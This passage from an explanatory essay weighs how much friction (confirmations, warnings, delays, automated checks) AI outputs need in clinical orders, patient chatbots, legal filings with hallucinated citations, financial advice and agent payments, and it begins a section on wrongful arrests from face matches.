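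Timing also matters when the AI takes part in the consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based tool that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information, and reports a sign of overreliance. A suggestion at that stage can influence which questions the doctor asks. If she stops asking about chest pain because the AI has suggested indigestion, a check at the end won't supply the missing information. The tool could withhold diagnoses until she has finished taking the history, or suggest only further questions before then. It should still interrupt immediately if it detects signs of an emergency.

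### When a patient asks a chatbot

A patient who asks a chatbot for advice usually has no medical training. No pharmacist reviews the answer, and the designer can't add a check at the point where the patient acts on it.

The most useful friction is probably a question that improves the answer. Suppose a patient on warfarin asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. If the chatbot first asks what other medicines they take, it can find out about the warfarin and change its advice. The question takes a few seconds, but the patient can see why it matters. A standing disclaimer takes no time, but it doesn't tell the patient about the risk of combining the two drugs.

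When a problem may be urgent, the interface should show emergency advice before asking any questions. Someone who describes crushing chest pain, for example, should first see advice to call an ambulance. Refusing to answer is rarely a good substitute for friction, because the patient may have nobody else to ask.

Even when the chatbot asks, the patient may forget a medicine, not know its name or give up after the fourth question. The chatbot should ask only what could change its advice, and state what it has assumed if the patient doesn't reply.

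### An emergency order and a routine message

The six questions from the weighing method give different answers for two outputs that the same doctor might review in one day.

The first is an order for adrenaline for a patient having anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can kill within minutes. The software has drafted the order from the doctor's spoken request for an injection into the thigh muscle. The draft could specify ten times the right dose, or injection into a vein, where a dose meant for muscle can be dangerous.

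The second is a reply to a patient who has asked whether her kidney test is back. The software has drafted two sentences saying that the result is normal and she should keep taking the same dose of her tablets.

| Question | Emergency order | Routine message |
|---|---|---|
| How often are outputs wrong? | Rarely, if the doctor stated the dose clearly | Varies with what the message claims |
| Can the user check the output? | Yes, at a glance, if the dose and route are prominent | Yes, if the test result is beside the draft |
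| Can the action be undone? | No | Partly, if a correction reaches the patient in time |
| What does delay cost? | Possibly the patient's life | Almost nothing for an hour or two |
| How often does the friction appear? | Rarely for one doctor | Many times a day, if it applies to every message |
| Who bears the harm? | The patient | The patient |

The adrenaline order should not require routine confirmation. The software can check whether the dose is within the usual range and the route is normal. If so, the doctor should be able to sign at once, with the patient's photograph and the dose clearly visible. If not, a soft warning should show the discrepancy and let her correct the order or override the warning in one step.

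Some invented figures show why a soft warning is better here than a hard stop. Suppose one draft in 200 contains a grave error, and a confirmation step catches a quarter of those errors. The step then prevents one grave error in every 800 orders. If the delay causes equally grave harm more often than that, the step does more harm than good. A two-second delay might be acceptable, but a phone call to the pharmacy almost certainly would not be. Now suppose the dose is outside the usual range, and one such draft in five contains a grave error. The same step then prevents one grave error in every 20 orders, which easily justifies a delay of a few seconds but still may not justify a phone call while the patient can't breathe.

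Friction also has a practical limit, because doctors in an emergency can give an order aloud and record it later. If the screen slows them down, they will do this more often, and the automatic dose check will come too late. Clinicians gave more orders aloud when hospitals restricted how many records they could open.

The routine message can bear more friction because a delay does little harm, but most messages don't need any. If a draft only confirms the time of an appointment, the software can check it against the calendar. Friction is worthwhile when a draft reports a result, gives a dose or advises the patient whether to seek care. For the kidney test, the software could leave the word "normal" out of the draft and show the latest and previous results next to the gap. The doctor would then fill in the conclusion herself.

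Suppose she reviews 40 drafts a day and ten contain a clinical claim. Checking those ten at 15 seconds each takes two and a half minutes. Adding the same step to all 40 would take ten minutes, and 30 of the prompts would be for drafts with no clinical claim, so she would have good reason to start clicking through the prompts.

The software could also hold these messages for an hour before sending them, so that the doctor can withdraw one. The hold is useful only if something makes her look again, such as a new test result that contradicts the draft. It should never apply to a message that tells a patient to go to hospital. Such messages may share an inbox with routine ones, so the software has to set the amount of friction based on both the draft and what the patient wrote. If the patient mentions chest pain and the draft only answers a question about the kidney test, the doctor needs to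 see the mention of chest pain first.

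## How much friction do legal outputs need?

When a judge finds an invented case in a court filing, the decision is often public, so AI errors are easier to count in law than in medicine. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334 cases, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

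About three in five of the American cases involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin largely attributes to better AI. The fall may shrink as he adds older decisions. His total is a minimum, because courts miss many invented citations and don't mention all the ones they notice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) adds that most decisions come from state trial courts and never reach the usual databases. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. His count can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings are free of errors.

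In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the court found that two lawyers who cited cases invented by ChatGPT had acted in bad faith, and imposed a $5,000 penalty. The case made the risk widely known, but Vaquill AI's count of similar American cases involving lawyers still rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 by mid-October 2026.

False citations can now have much worse consequences. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a trademark dispute in New York. The defendant's lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He then filed two more documents with false citations, one of them in response to the court's order to explain the first brief. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without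 a trial. In October the judge awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs against the lawyer.

### Three kinds of error

A citation can go wrong in three main ways: the case doesn't exist, the quotation is false, or the case is real but doesn't support the claim. According to UA.News' *The ECHR suspended a Romanian lawyer for two years* (2026), one lawyer made all three errors in her filings at the European Court of Human Rights, citing nonexistent decisions, nonexistent paragraphs of real rulings, and real cases that were irrelevant to her arguments or contradicted them.

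Software can look up a case and search its text for a quotation. Judging whether the case supports a claim takes more interpretation, so it seems sensible to focus a lawyer's attention there. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, offer a good test of this argument. They planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs written before 2022, added AI-written summaries of rulings, and asked AI systems with search tools to find the errors.

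The table compares GPT-5's results with the errors that turn up in court. The shares in the middle column come from an analysis by the company LawDistrict, described in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

| Error | Share of 3,609 documented errors | Share of test errors that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 53% | Over 80% |
| The quotation is false | 20% | 95% |
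| The case doesn't support the claim | 26% | 83% |

Software did better on unsupported claims than the argument assumes. But Liu and colleagues created many of these errors by altering a statement of the ruling to make it wrong, and a subtle overstatement is probably harder to catch. Unsupported claims are probably also more common than the documented errors suggest, since a busy judge can spot a missing case more easily than a misread one.

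False alarms are a bigger problem. Only 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error. For Claude Code running Opus 4.8, the share was 76%, but it found only 63% of the errors. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset were wrong, far more than in a careful lawyer's brief. In a brief with 60 citations and only one wrong, the same false-alarm rates would mean GPT-5 flagged about 24 correct citations and Claude Code about four. These estimates are rough because the systems flagged passages, and one citation can contain several.

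Some false alarms come from gaps in free databases. The test included 132 genuine citations that could not be found in CourtListener, a free collection of American court records. GPT-5 flagged 25% of them as errors, and an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged 66%. A failed lookup should therefore prompt a lawyer to search elsewhere rather than block the filing. A lawyer who subscribes to Westlaw, a commercial legal database, can usually find out quickly whether the citation is real.

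### How often legal research tools are wrong

Legal research tools reduce fabrication by retrieving real documents before they answer, but their answers may still not follow from those documents. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight such systems that researchers had built for the purpose. On questions about the GDPR, the European data protection law, between 20% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence didn't support. Between 5% and 24% contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted.

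The best system's rate on a French-language civil code was only 8%, but the published figures for that code are inconsistent. Several systems are reported as having more answers with a contradicted claim than answers with a contradicted or unsupported claim, which is impossible under the paper's definitions.

Das and colleagues cite an earlier study that found errors in about one in six queries to commercial tools. That figure may be out of date. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes rapidly, and that each covers particular tools on a particular task. A firm that wants an error rate for its own product will have to audit a sample of answers.

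The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) examined 16 instances in which Westlaw's AI wrongly concluded that a state's law allowed "voluntary contributions" to reduce a rate. For Alabama and Florida, the AI cited regulations about protests and appeals. For Virginia, it answered yes despite stating that the statutes didn't mention the deadline in question. Confirming that the Alabama and Florida regulations exist wouldn't reveal that they concern something else.

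An answer that cites an accurate source can still mislead if it is too broad. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a real federal rule for a 30-day limit on appeals. The rule covers most civil appeals, but a defendant in a criminal case generally has only 14 days. A defense lawyer who checks only that the rule contains "30 days" may still miss her client's deadline.

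This evidence suggests the argument is mostly right. Software should first check every citation and quotation, and could also flag claims that look unsupported. The lawyer should then concentrate on judging whether the source supports the claim for the particular client and court.

### Certificates

Some courts require a signed statement about AI. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) describes one version, in which lawyers and unrepresented people must certify either that they didn't use generative AI or that a human checked any AI-generated text for accuracy. Other courts ask filers to label AI-assisted work. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal website Above the Law, predicts that labelling will soon be useless because nearly all legal software will include AI, so almost every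 brief would carry the label.

A lawyer's signature already makes her responsible for what she files, so a certificate mainly reminds her of an existing duty. She can sign it without having done what it certifies, just as the prescribers who promised to monitor their patients often failed to do so.

Charlotin's count can't show whether certificates reduce errors, because it doesn't record how many AI-assisted filings each court receives. A court may also adopt a certificate because it has had many bad filings, which would make the rule look ineffective. A fairer test would introduce the requirement in randomly chosen courts first and audit a sample of citations in every court.

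The penalties alone may not make checking worthwhile for a lawyer. Suppose reading the cited passages in a brief takes three hours at $300 an hour, or $900. In American cases that involved lawyers and recorded a sum of money, Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000. For a lawyer who cared only about a fine of that size, the reading would have to prevent a fine in at least three of every ten briefs to be worth its cost. This calculation leaves out her reputation and, more importantly, her client, who can lose the case because of her mistake.

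Certificates may work better when courts use them selectively. Vaquill AI reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for everyone but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm it had sanctioned. A targeted requirement like this puts the burden on lawyers with a record of errors, and judges have more reason to read certificates when they see few of them.

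### Sign-off rules and opened sources

Law firms can require a second person to approve a brief. In its guidance, the American Bar Association tells managing lawyers to set clear AI policies, but says the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A partner who approves many briefs may gradually stop reading them, and even a careful review does not cover later changes to the text.

In a Louisiana case described in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it, and the judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. Lawyers at a Maryland firm said they had researched their cases in Westlaw, but an AI editing tool then introduced errors into the briefs, according to The Daily Record's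 *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026).

The final check therefore has to come after the last AI edit. Drafting software could save each quotation once somebody has verified it, and require a new check only if its wording changes. That would have caught the Maryland errors without making anyone reread the rest of the brief.

Errors from outside legal software also reach filings. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian, describes a senior English prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation of how she came to rely on it "unsatisfactory". A check on the finished document can catch an error like this, which friction inside a legal research tool would miss.

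Other frictions make the filer produce something. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) summarises Shay Elbaum's proposal to require filers to attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. A filer who can't find a copy learns that something is wrong, and a judge can read the case immediately. But a filer can still attach a case without reading it.

Liu and colleagues cite an Ohio federal court that said it would disregard citations without a pinpoint, the exact page that supports the claim. Before AI, supplying a pinpoint usually meant finding the passage. Now a chatbot can supply a plausible page number. GPT-5 found only 53% of the wrong pinpoints in the test. Requiring a pinpoint works as a check only if the person gets it from the source, just as entering a dose doesn't work as a check if the doctor copies it from the screen.

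A more demanding version would open the court's opinion beside the draft and ask the lawyer to highlight the sentence that supports her claim. If she can't find one, she has to change the claim or the citation. Displaying the source alone would probably do less, since cited sources made physicians more willing to accept wrong answers. This is an inference from other fields, and the design needs a trial with lawyers.

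### When the user has no lawyer

These frictions rely on a user who can check the law and is held responsible for mistakes. A tenant who asks a chatbot how to respond to an eviction notice may not know that AI invents cases, and probably doesn't have Westlaw. Liu and colleagues note that commercial databases can cost up to $100 a query, while free American ones are incomplete. Canada has a free database with generally complete coverage of recent court decisions, so a tribunal there could reasonably say that checking a case takes "a simple search". The same duty to verify is therefore much harder to meet in the United States than in Canada.

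The tenant may also get worse answers than a lawyer would. Das and colleagues found that questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally led to fewer errors than questions written from a citizen's. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that the most likely and most concerning failure is for a model to accept a user's mistaken premise and build on it. If the tenant writes "I have 30 days to reply, so what should I say?" but the deadline is actually three weeks earlier, the chatbot may draft a good letter without correcting the mistake, and the tenant may send it too late.

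The usual precaution is a warning to consult a lawyer, which may be useful to people who can afford one but may lead others to disregard the only help available to them. In an invented example, 100 tenants ask a chatbot about a deadline and it gives 90 of them the right date. A warning leads 20 of the 100 to disregard the answer, regardless of whether it is right. If none of the 20 can find a lawyer, 18 lose a correct answer, and the other two avoid a wrong date but still don't know the right one. Any general warning has this problem because it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

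Leaving people alone with the chatbot isn't safe either. One American who represented himself hired a cheap online consultant who used AI to prepare his appeal. At least 22 of the 24 cases cited in his brief were fabricated, according to Charlotin's page for the database. The court dismissed the appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000.

An automatic check, rather than friction, often helps such users most. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest that chatbot companies build citation checks into their free products, and that courts screen documents at or before filing. Court screening would cover every filer, whichever AI they used. It should give a warning and a link to a free lookup tool rather than block the filing, because a block would reject citations to genuine cases that the database lacks. People without a lawyer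 would often be the least able to get past it.

### A court filing and a question about a deadline

The six weighing questions show how different these two users' needs are.

| Question | Lawyer's court filing | Tenant's question about a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| How often are outputs wrong? | Depends on the tool and the claim | Probably more often, if he omits a fact or starts from a mistake |
| Can the user check the output? | Yes, with a database and enough time | Often only by asking the court or a free adviser |
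| Can the action be undone? | Partly, if she corrects the record quickly | Often not, once he has missed the deadline |
| What does delay cost? | Little, unless the brief is due that day | Time he needs to respond |
| How often does the friction appear? | Up to once per citation | Once or twice |
| Who bears the harm? | Mainly the client | The tenant |

A court filing can bear a lot of friction. Software should check all the citations and quotations and show the lawyer only the ones it can't confirm. It should then require her to highlight the supporting sentence in the source for each citation on which the argument depends. If there are 15 of these and each takes three minutes, the step adds 45 minutes for a lawyer who had planned to skip the reading, and much less for one who has already read the cases. She still has a duty to verify the other citations, but requiring this step for every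 one would encourage her to highlight the first sentence she sees.

Lawyers need a way to skip the checking step when a filing is urgent. If a brief is due at midnight, missing the deadline could do more harm than one weak citation. The software could let the lawyer file while it keeps a list of the claims she hasn't checked, so she can review them the next morning and correct any errors. The Ninth Circuit said its sanctions might have been lighter if the lawyers had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they moved to correct their filing.

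As with the patient who asks about ibuprofen, the chatbot should ask the tenant only what could change its answer: where he lives, whether the paper came from his landlord or a court, and when he received it. It should ask even if he has stated a deadline, because he may have it wrong. It can then answer, giving the rule, the facts it has assumed, and contact details for the court and any free legal service. This is far more useful than just telling him to find a lawyer.

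If the chatbot gives the tenant a deadline that is a day late, he could lose his home, whereas one that is a few days early may only mean a rushed evening. So if the chatbot can't determine which of two deadlines applies, it should give him the earlier one and explain why. If the earlier date has already passed, though, he might conclude that he has lost and do nothing, so the chatbot should tell him to contact the court the same day and ask whether he can still respond.

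## How much friction do financial outputs need?

Someone who gets wrong pension advice from a chatbot may not find out for 20 years, whereas a tenant who gets a wrong deadline will probably find out within weeks. People therefore have much less chance to learn which financial answers to check.

A chatbot's designer can add friction only to the conversation, because people usually act on the advice somewhere else. An investment platform can test customers or make them wait before they trade, and a bank can hold a payment.

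### Advice that people act on elsewhere

In September 2025, Which?, a British consumer group, put 40 questions about money, law, health and travel to six AI tools. Its experts gave the tools overall scores from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. In one question, researchers asked how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, deliberately overstating the £20,000 limit on what people could put into these tax-free accounts each year. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules.

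In 2026, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 personal finance questions. Accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. Experts gave these scores, so 58% doesn't mean 42% of the answers were wrong. Google objected that 15 questions aren't a representative sample, and OpenAI said its own tests with search switched on gave different results. Perplexity came first overall in 2025 and joint last in 2026, so the rankings are a poor guide to which tool to use.

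The errors are more useful because they suggest what would have prevented them. When the researchers asked about travel insurance without naming a country, ChatGPT and Gemini described insurers that look back 60 to 180 days for medical conditions. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. One question about where the user lives would have fixed this. Copilot and Google quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. That error would be easier to spot if each rate came with its tax year. ChatGPT also invented a savings account. Software could check the account against a current list, since questioning the user wouldn't help.

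Chatbots can already ask such questions. When the researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, all five tools asked for a salary and three also asked about the deposit.

Many people rely on these answers. In a survey of 4,189 British adults that accompanied the 2025 test, 51% said they used AI to search the web, and 47% of those trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. Which? reported that 17% of respondents relied on AI for financial advice, but UKTN's *Consumer group warns against trusting AI financial advice* (2025) describes this group as one in six AI users rather than one in six adults. If the AI users are the 51% who search with it, about one in 12 adults relied on AI for financial advice.

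Figures for losses are weaker. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com is a platform for professional services, so it gains if people distrust chatbots. The figure also lacks a comparison with people who took advice from a human or from nobody. A loss doesn't prove the advice was bad, because sensible investments can lose value.

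### Why people don't learn when to check

Pawan Jain, a finance professor who cites that survey in Daily Maverick, thinks 19% is probably too low, because people can report only the losses they notice. He calls financial advice a "credence good", meaning customers often can't judge its quality even after buying and using it. A tax mistake may surface only in an audit, and a poor plan for drawing a pension may do no visible harm until the stock market falls.

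Jain gives the example of Suzy, a 63-year-old American who asks a chatbot when to claim her state pension and how to manage her retirement savings. The chatbot may have ignored her spouse's age and poor health, which can reverse the answer about when to claim. The savings conversion it recommends may also raise her medical premiums two years later, and she is unlikely to connect the increase with the chatbot's advice.

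Suppose ten people follow a chatbot's advice about drawing their pensions, and three of them get bad advice. If markets rise for the next five years, all ten will probably think the advice was good, and some will recommend the chatbot to their friends. They will trust the chatbot more because of this experience, but they won't be better at telling good advice from bad.

Friction therefore has to provide some of the missing feedback before people act. A chatbot could state the assumption most likely to change its answer, such as "this assumes you have no spouse". Suzy can check that immediately, although she can't check the retirement calculation. The statement also gives her a reason to call an adviser. Jain's main worry is that a confident answer will stop people from seeking good advice.

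A general warning about risk can also do harm. TISA's *Risk Warnings Summary Report* (2024) found that over 40% of women with more than £5,000 in cash accounts avoided investing because they didn't want to put money into something risky. In TISA's experiment, a warning that also highlighted long-run returns increased the amount invested by 21% among women and 7% among men. TISA is a trade body for the investment industry, and investing more isn't always wise. But someone who keeps 30 years of savings in cash because of a standard warning may have rejected good advice.

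### Tests and waits before a trade

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has some of the most detailed friction rules in any field. FCA's *Strengthening our financial promotion rules for high-risk investments* (2022) introduced stronger risk warnings from December 2022 and the rest of the package from February 2023. Similar rules for cryptocurrency followed in October 2023, though firms could delay the main frictions until January 2024. A new customer who wants to buy cryptocurrency now faces several steps:

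- The firm shows a risk warning that includes his name and a link to a summary of the risks.
- He signs a statement of which type of investor he is. Ordinary customers must limit high-risk investments to 10% of their net assets.
- He takes an "appropriateness test" of whether he understands the risks.
- He waits at least 24 hours between asking for an offer that he can act on and seeing it. The firm must then make leaving as prominent an option as continuing.

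According to BDO's *High-risk investments*, people who retake the test face a separate wait of at least 24 hours, which applies from the second attempt onwards.

The FCA ran three online experiments before it made the rules. *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* (Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2022) reports that 45% of new investors who chose their own investments didn't know they might lose money. In the first experiment, people understood the risks better with clearer, more prominent warnings than with the usual "your capital is at risk".

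The second experiment measured the effect of information separately from that of friction. In *Pausing, reading, and reflecting*, Farghly, Hayes and colleagues (2022) had 4,008 people use a mock crowdfunding website. A short summary of the risks raised the chance of answering a question about them correctly by 8.3 percentage points, from roughly 55%. Adding two tick-boxes or two text boxes did not significantly increase it further.

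Tick-boxes may even have discouraged reading. People who had to tick them were significantly less likely to open the full risk information than people who saw only the summary, perhaps because ticking the boxes made them feel they had already dealt with the risks. A pop-up with the person's name and a large button linking to more information did best, with a gain of 14.1 points. Farghly and colleagues attribute its advantage almost entirely to the button, which led more people to the information.

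The third experiment asked 8,094 people to certify that they were wealthy or experienced enough for certain investments. In a separate survey, only 16% said they met the criteria, but more than half of the control group certified that they did. Asking people to tick the specific criteria they met and write down supporting evidence reduced the share who certified, but it stayed well above 16%. Adding a time delay before they could submit the form made no further difference.

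That result is weak evidence against the 24-hour wait, because a pause on a form is very different from a day away from the website, when excitement can fade and a friend can object. The experiments also used hypothetical investments, so they don't show what people would do with their own money.

Rules can also fail because firms follow them badly. The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) reports that all the firms it sampled had introduced the 24-hour wait, but customers could easily pass many of the firms' tests without understanding anything. In some tests, "all of the above" was correct whenever it appeared, and in another the right answer was always much longer than the others. Some firms also prompted customers to change figures that didn't fit their chosen investor category, and kept no record of the original figures.

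The review checked whether firms followed the rules, not whether customers made better decisions or lost less money. Counting people who leave during the wait wouldn't show this either, because some of them may have given up an investment that suited them. A fair evaluation would randomly vary the wait and compare what people bought, how much they could afford to lose and whether they regretted it. Linklaters' *Rebalancing risk in UK retail investments* reports that the FCA has asked whether the appropriateness test needs to change. Chatbots are another reason to consider changing the test, since a customer can paste the questions into one and copy the answers.

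### Payments and coached victims

Many banks compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account, and warn the customer if the two differ. This works well against slips, such as a mistyped account number. It can also catch a forged invoice that names a real company but gives the fraudster's account details. If an AI tool drafts the payment from that invoice, the check still works because it uses the bank's records. However, it can raise false alarms over nicknames and trading names, and a matching name does not show that the account holder is honest.

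Fraud is harder to stop when the customer intends to make the payment. Suppose a caller claims to be from a customer's bank and tells her to move her savings to a "safe account". He says the bank will show a warning because its software has no record that he is helping her. He adds that a corrupt employee may be watching, so if anyone asks, she should say she is paying a builder. When the warning appears as he predicted, she trusts him more. Because she says she is paying a builder, the bank shows her advice about building work, which doesn't describe the fraud she is facing.

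A better warning would describe the scam caller's script, including the instruction to lie. But the caller can prepare the customer for that warning too, so the bank also needs time, as well as evidence from sources other than the customer.

Evans and Patel (2024) explain in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* that British banks used to be able to warn a customer but generally had to carry out a valid order. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) changed this from 30 October 2024 for sterling payments that customers make within the UK. A bank may now delay such a payment if, by the end of the next business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.

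The bank can use the delay only to investigate whether to make the payment. It must end the delay as soon as it finishes investigating, and no later than the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 Gives Banks More Time* (2024) describes this as up to 72 hours for investigation, but because weekends don't count, a bank that receives an order on a Friday could hold it until the following Thursday.

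The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything she needs to do. A fraudster who is still on the phone can use this notice to coach her again. But the bank can also contact a "relevant third party", whose answers the fraudster can't script. For example, it could ask the receiving bank whether the account is new or has already attracted complaints.

Whether delays are worthwhile depends on how many honest payments they affect. In an invented example, 20 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. A detector flags 12 of them and one in every thousand honest payments, so the bank holds 12 fraudulent and about 100 honest payments. If the hold stops half of the 12, at £3,000 each, it saves £18,000, or £180 for each honest payment delayed. Most people could accept a late birthday present for that saving, but not a failed house purchase. The regulations require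 the bank to pay any charges and interest that a delay causes, but don't mention losses such as the failed purchase.

The effect of banks' new power to delay payments would be hard to measure from national fraud figures. The FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024) notes that banks have had to reimburse most victims of this fraud since 7 October 2024, just over three weeks before the delay power began. Reimbursement gives banks a strong reason to improve all their checks, so a fall in fraud after that October wouldn't show that delays caused it. Banks could learn more by recording how many held payments turned out to be legitimate and what harm each delay caused the customer.

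### Consent when an agent pays

A customer can't sensibly approve every purchase an agent makes, because people given frequent permission prompts accept almost all of them. Payment protocols let her approve limits in advance instead. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* records her consent in two digitally signed documents: a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay.

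If the customer is present, she sees the final basket and approves it. If she isn't, she approves constraints beforehand, and the agent later signs a specific purchase with its own digital key. The merchant and the provider of the payment details then check that the purchase fits her constraints. These checks and the screen where she gives consent must run in ordinary, predictable code, not a language model, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker.

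The FIDO Alliance is an industry body that sets authentication standards. Its chief technology officer, Kaushik, reports that Google has contributed AP2 to the alliance and that Mastercard has contributed a related system for proving what a user authorised. PayPal lists budgets, product categories and timing among the conditions a user can approve in advance.

Spending limits can replace confirmations that only check whether a purchase follows a known rule. Software can reliably check that a basket costs less than £100, but it can't tell from the price that the agent has bought a £90 train ticket for the wrong day. The customer also needs a limit on total spending, because 40 payments of £50 add up to £2,000, and preferably a list of approved shops.

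The weighing formula can help decide when the agent should still ask. Suppose one purchase in 200 is wrong, asking the user catches half of these errors, and answering takes 20 seconds, which costs 10p at £18 an hour. Ignoring wrongful rejections, asking is worthwhile only if a wrong purchase would cost more than £40. The threshold should be higher for things that are easy to return and lower for purchases from an unfamiliar seller, where errors and fraud are more likely.

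Most of the friction should come when the customer sets the limits. In AP2, the agent writes the mandates. If the customer asks for two concert tickets for £200 in total and the agent writes £200 each, she may approve the mistake. The consent screen could leave the total blank for her to fill in. That takes a few seconds, and the limit then applies to every purchase under the mandate.

The signed record can help settle a dispute, but it proves only what she approved, not that she understood it. AP2 leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others. If banks treat a mandate as proof that the customer accepted every loss within its limits, the mandate will protect the banks much as a tick-box protects a software supplier.

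### When money goes in easily and comes out slowly

The FCA found that some cryptocurrency firms made it harder for customers to leave the sign-up process than to continue. Some also accepted deposits during the 24-hour wait without explaining the withdrawal fees. Customers who changed their minds during the wait could therefore have to pay to get their money back, which turns protective friction into sludge.

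An auditor could detect whether a firm makes withdrawing money harder than depositing it by comparing the steps, time and fees for each. Some extra checks on withdrawals are justified, because a thief who gets into an account will try to empty it. But thieves usually send the money to a new account, so a firm can check withdrawals to new accounts and still return money quickly to the account it came from. Cancelling an agent's permission to spend should take no more effort than granting it. AP2 recommends that advance permissions expire as soon as the agent has had enough time to finish its task, which protects customers who forget to cancel.

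### A pension transfer and a small routine payment

Suppose a chatbot advises a 58-year-old to give up a workplace pension that guarantees an income for life and move its value into a fund he invests himself. Another customer's AI agent pays the same window cleaner £30 every month.

| Question | Pension transfer | Routine payment |
|---|---|---|
| How often are outputs wrong? | Often enough to worry about, because the answer depends on personal details | Very rarely, if the payee and amount haven't changed |
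| Can the user check the output? | Only partly, and he may not see the result for decades | Yes, by looking at past payments |
| Can the action be undone? | Usually not | Often, by asking the window cleaner to return the money |
| What does delay cost? | Little, if he won't draw the pension for years | Little, but each prompt takes time |
| How often does the friction appear? | Once or twice in a lifetime | Every month, and for every similar payment |
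| Who bears the harm? | The saver and any dependants | The customer, for up to £30 |

The pension transfer justifies a lot of friction. Before it recommends anything, the chatbot should ask whether the pension guarantees an income, whether a partner would receive part of it after his death, and who suggested the transfer. The last question may reveal a fraud. The chatbot should then direct him to an independent adviser and give him a summary of the facts to take along. If the advice costs £2,000 and a bad transfer would cost him £50,000, the advice is worth paying for when it prevents a bad transfer in more than one case in 25.

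The pension provider controls the transfer, so it should add a check even if the chatbot doesn't. It could show the customer the yearly income he would lose beside the sum he would receive, and ask him to write down how he plans to replace that income. It should also phone him on a number it already holds and wait a week before making the transfer. But the provider may lose fees when he leaves, so the wait needs a fixed end, and an outside body should handle any complaint that the provider is obstructing the transfer.

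The window cleaner's £30 payment needs no confirmation, because it falls below the £40 threshold in the earlier example and a repeat payment is less likely to be wrong than a new purchase. The software can check that the account, amount and date match previous months, then send a receipt. If the account details change, it should stop and ask the customer, because a message saying that the window cleaner has switched banks may come from a fraudster. She can check by calling the number she already has for him.

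## How much friction do outputs about a person's identity need?

People have less reason to heed a warning when ignoring it would harm someone else. A bank customer who ignores a warning about a payee's details risks her own money, but a detective who ignores one about a face match risks another person's freedom. Similarly, a recruiter who sees a program's guess that an applicant is gay has less reason to heed a warning about it, because the applicant would bear the harm. Doctors who order a drug for the wrong patient also harm someone else, but a detective may never have met the person he is about to have arrested.

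Identity matches and guesses about a person's characteristics can both put someone other than the user at risk. When a chatbot's reply depends on what users have disclosed about themselves, the person at risk is usually the user.

### What went wrong in the wrongful arrests

In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman in Tennessee, at gunpoint. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank thefts committed more than 1,200 miles away. They had run a face search on the photo on the thief's fake identity card, and the software returned one of Lipps's social media pictures as a possible match. She spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges because her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time.

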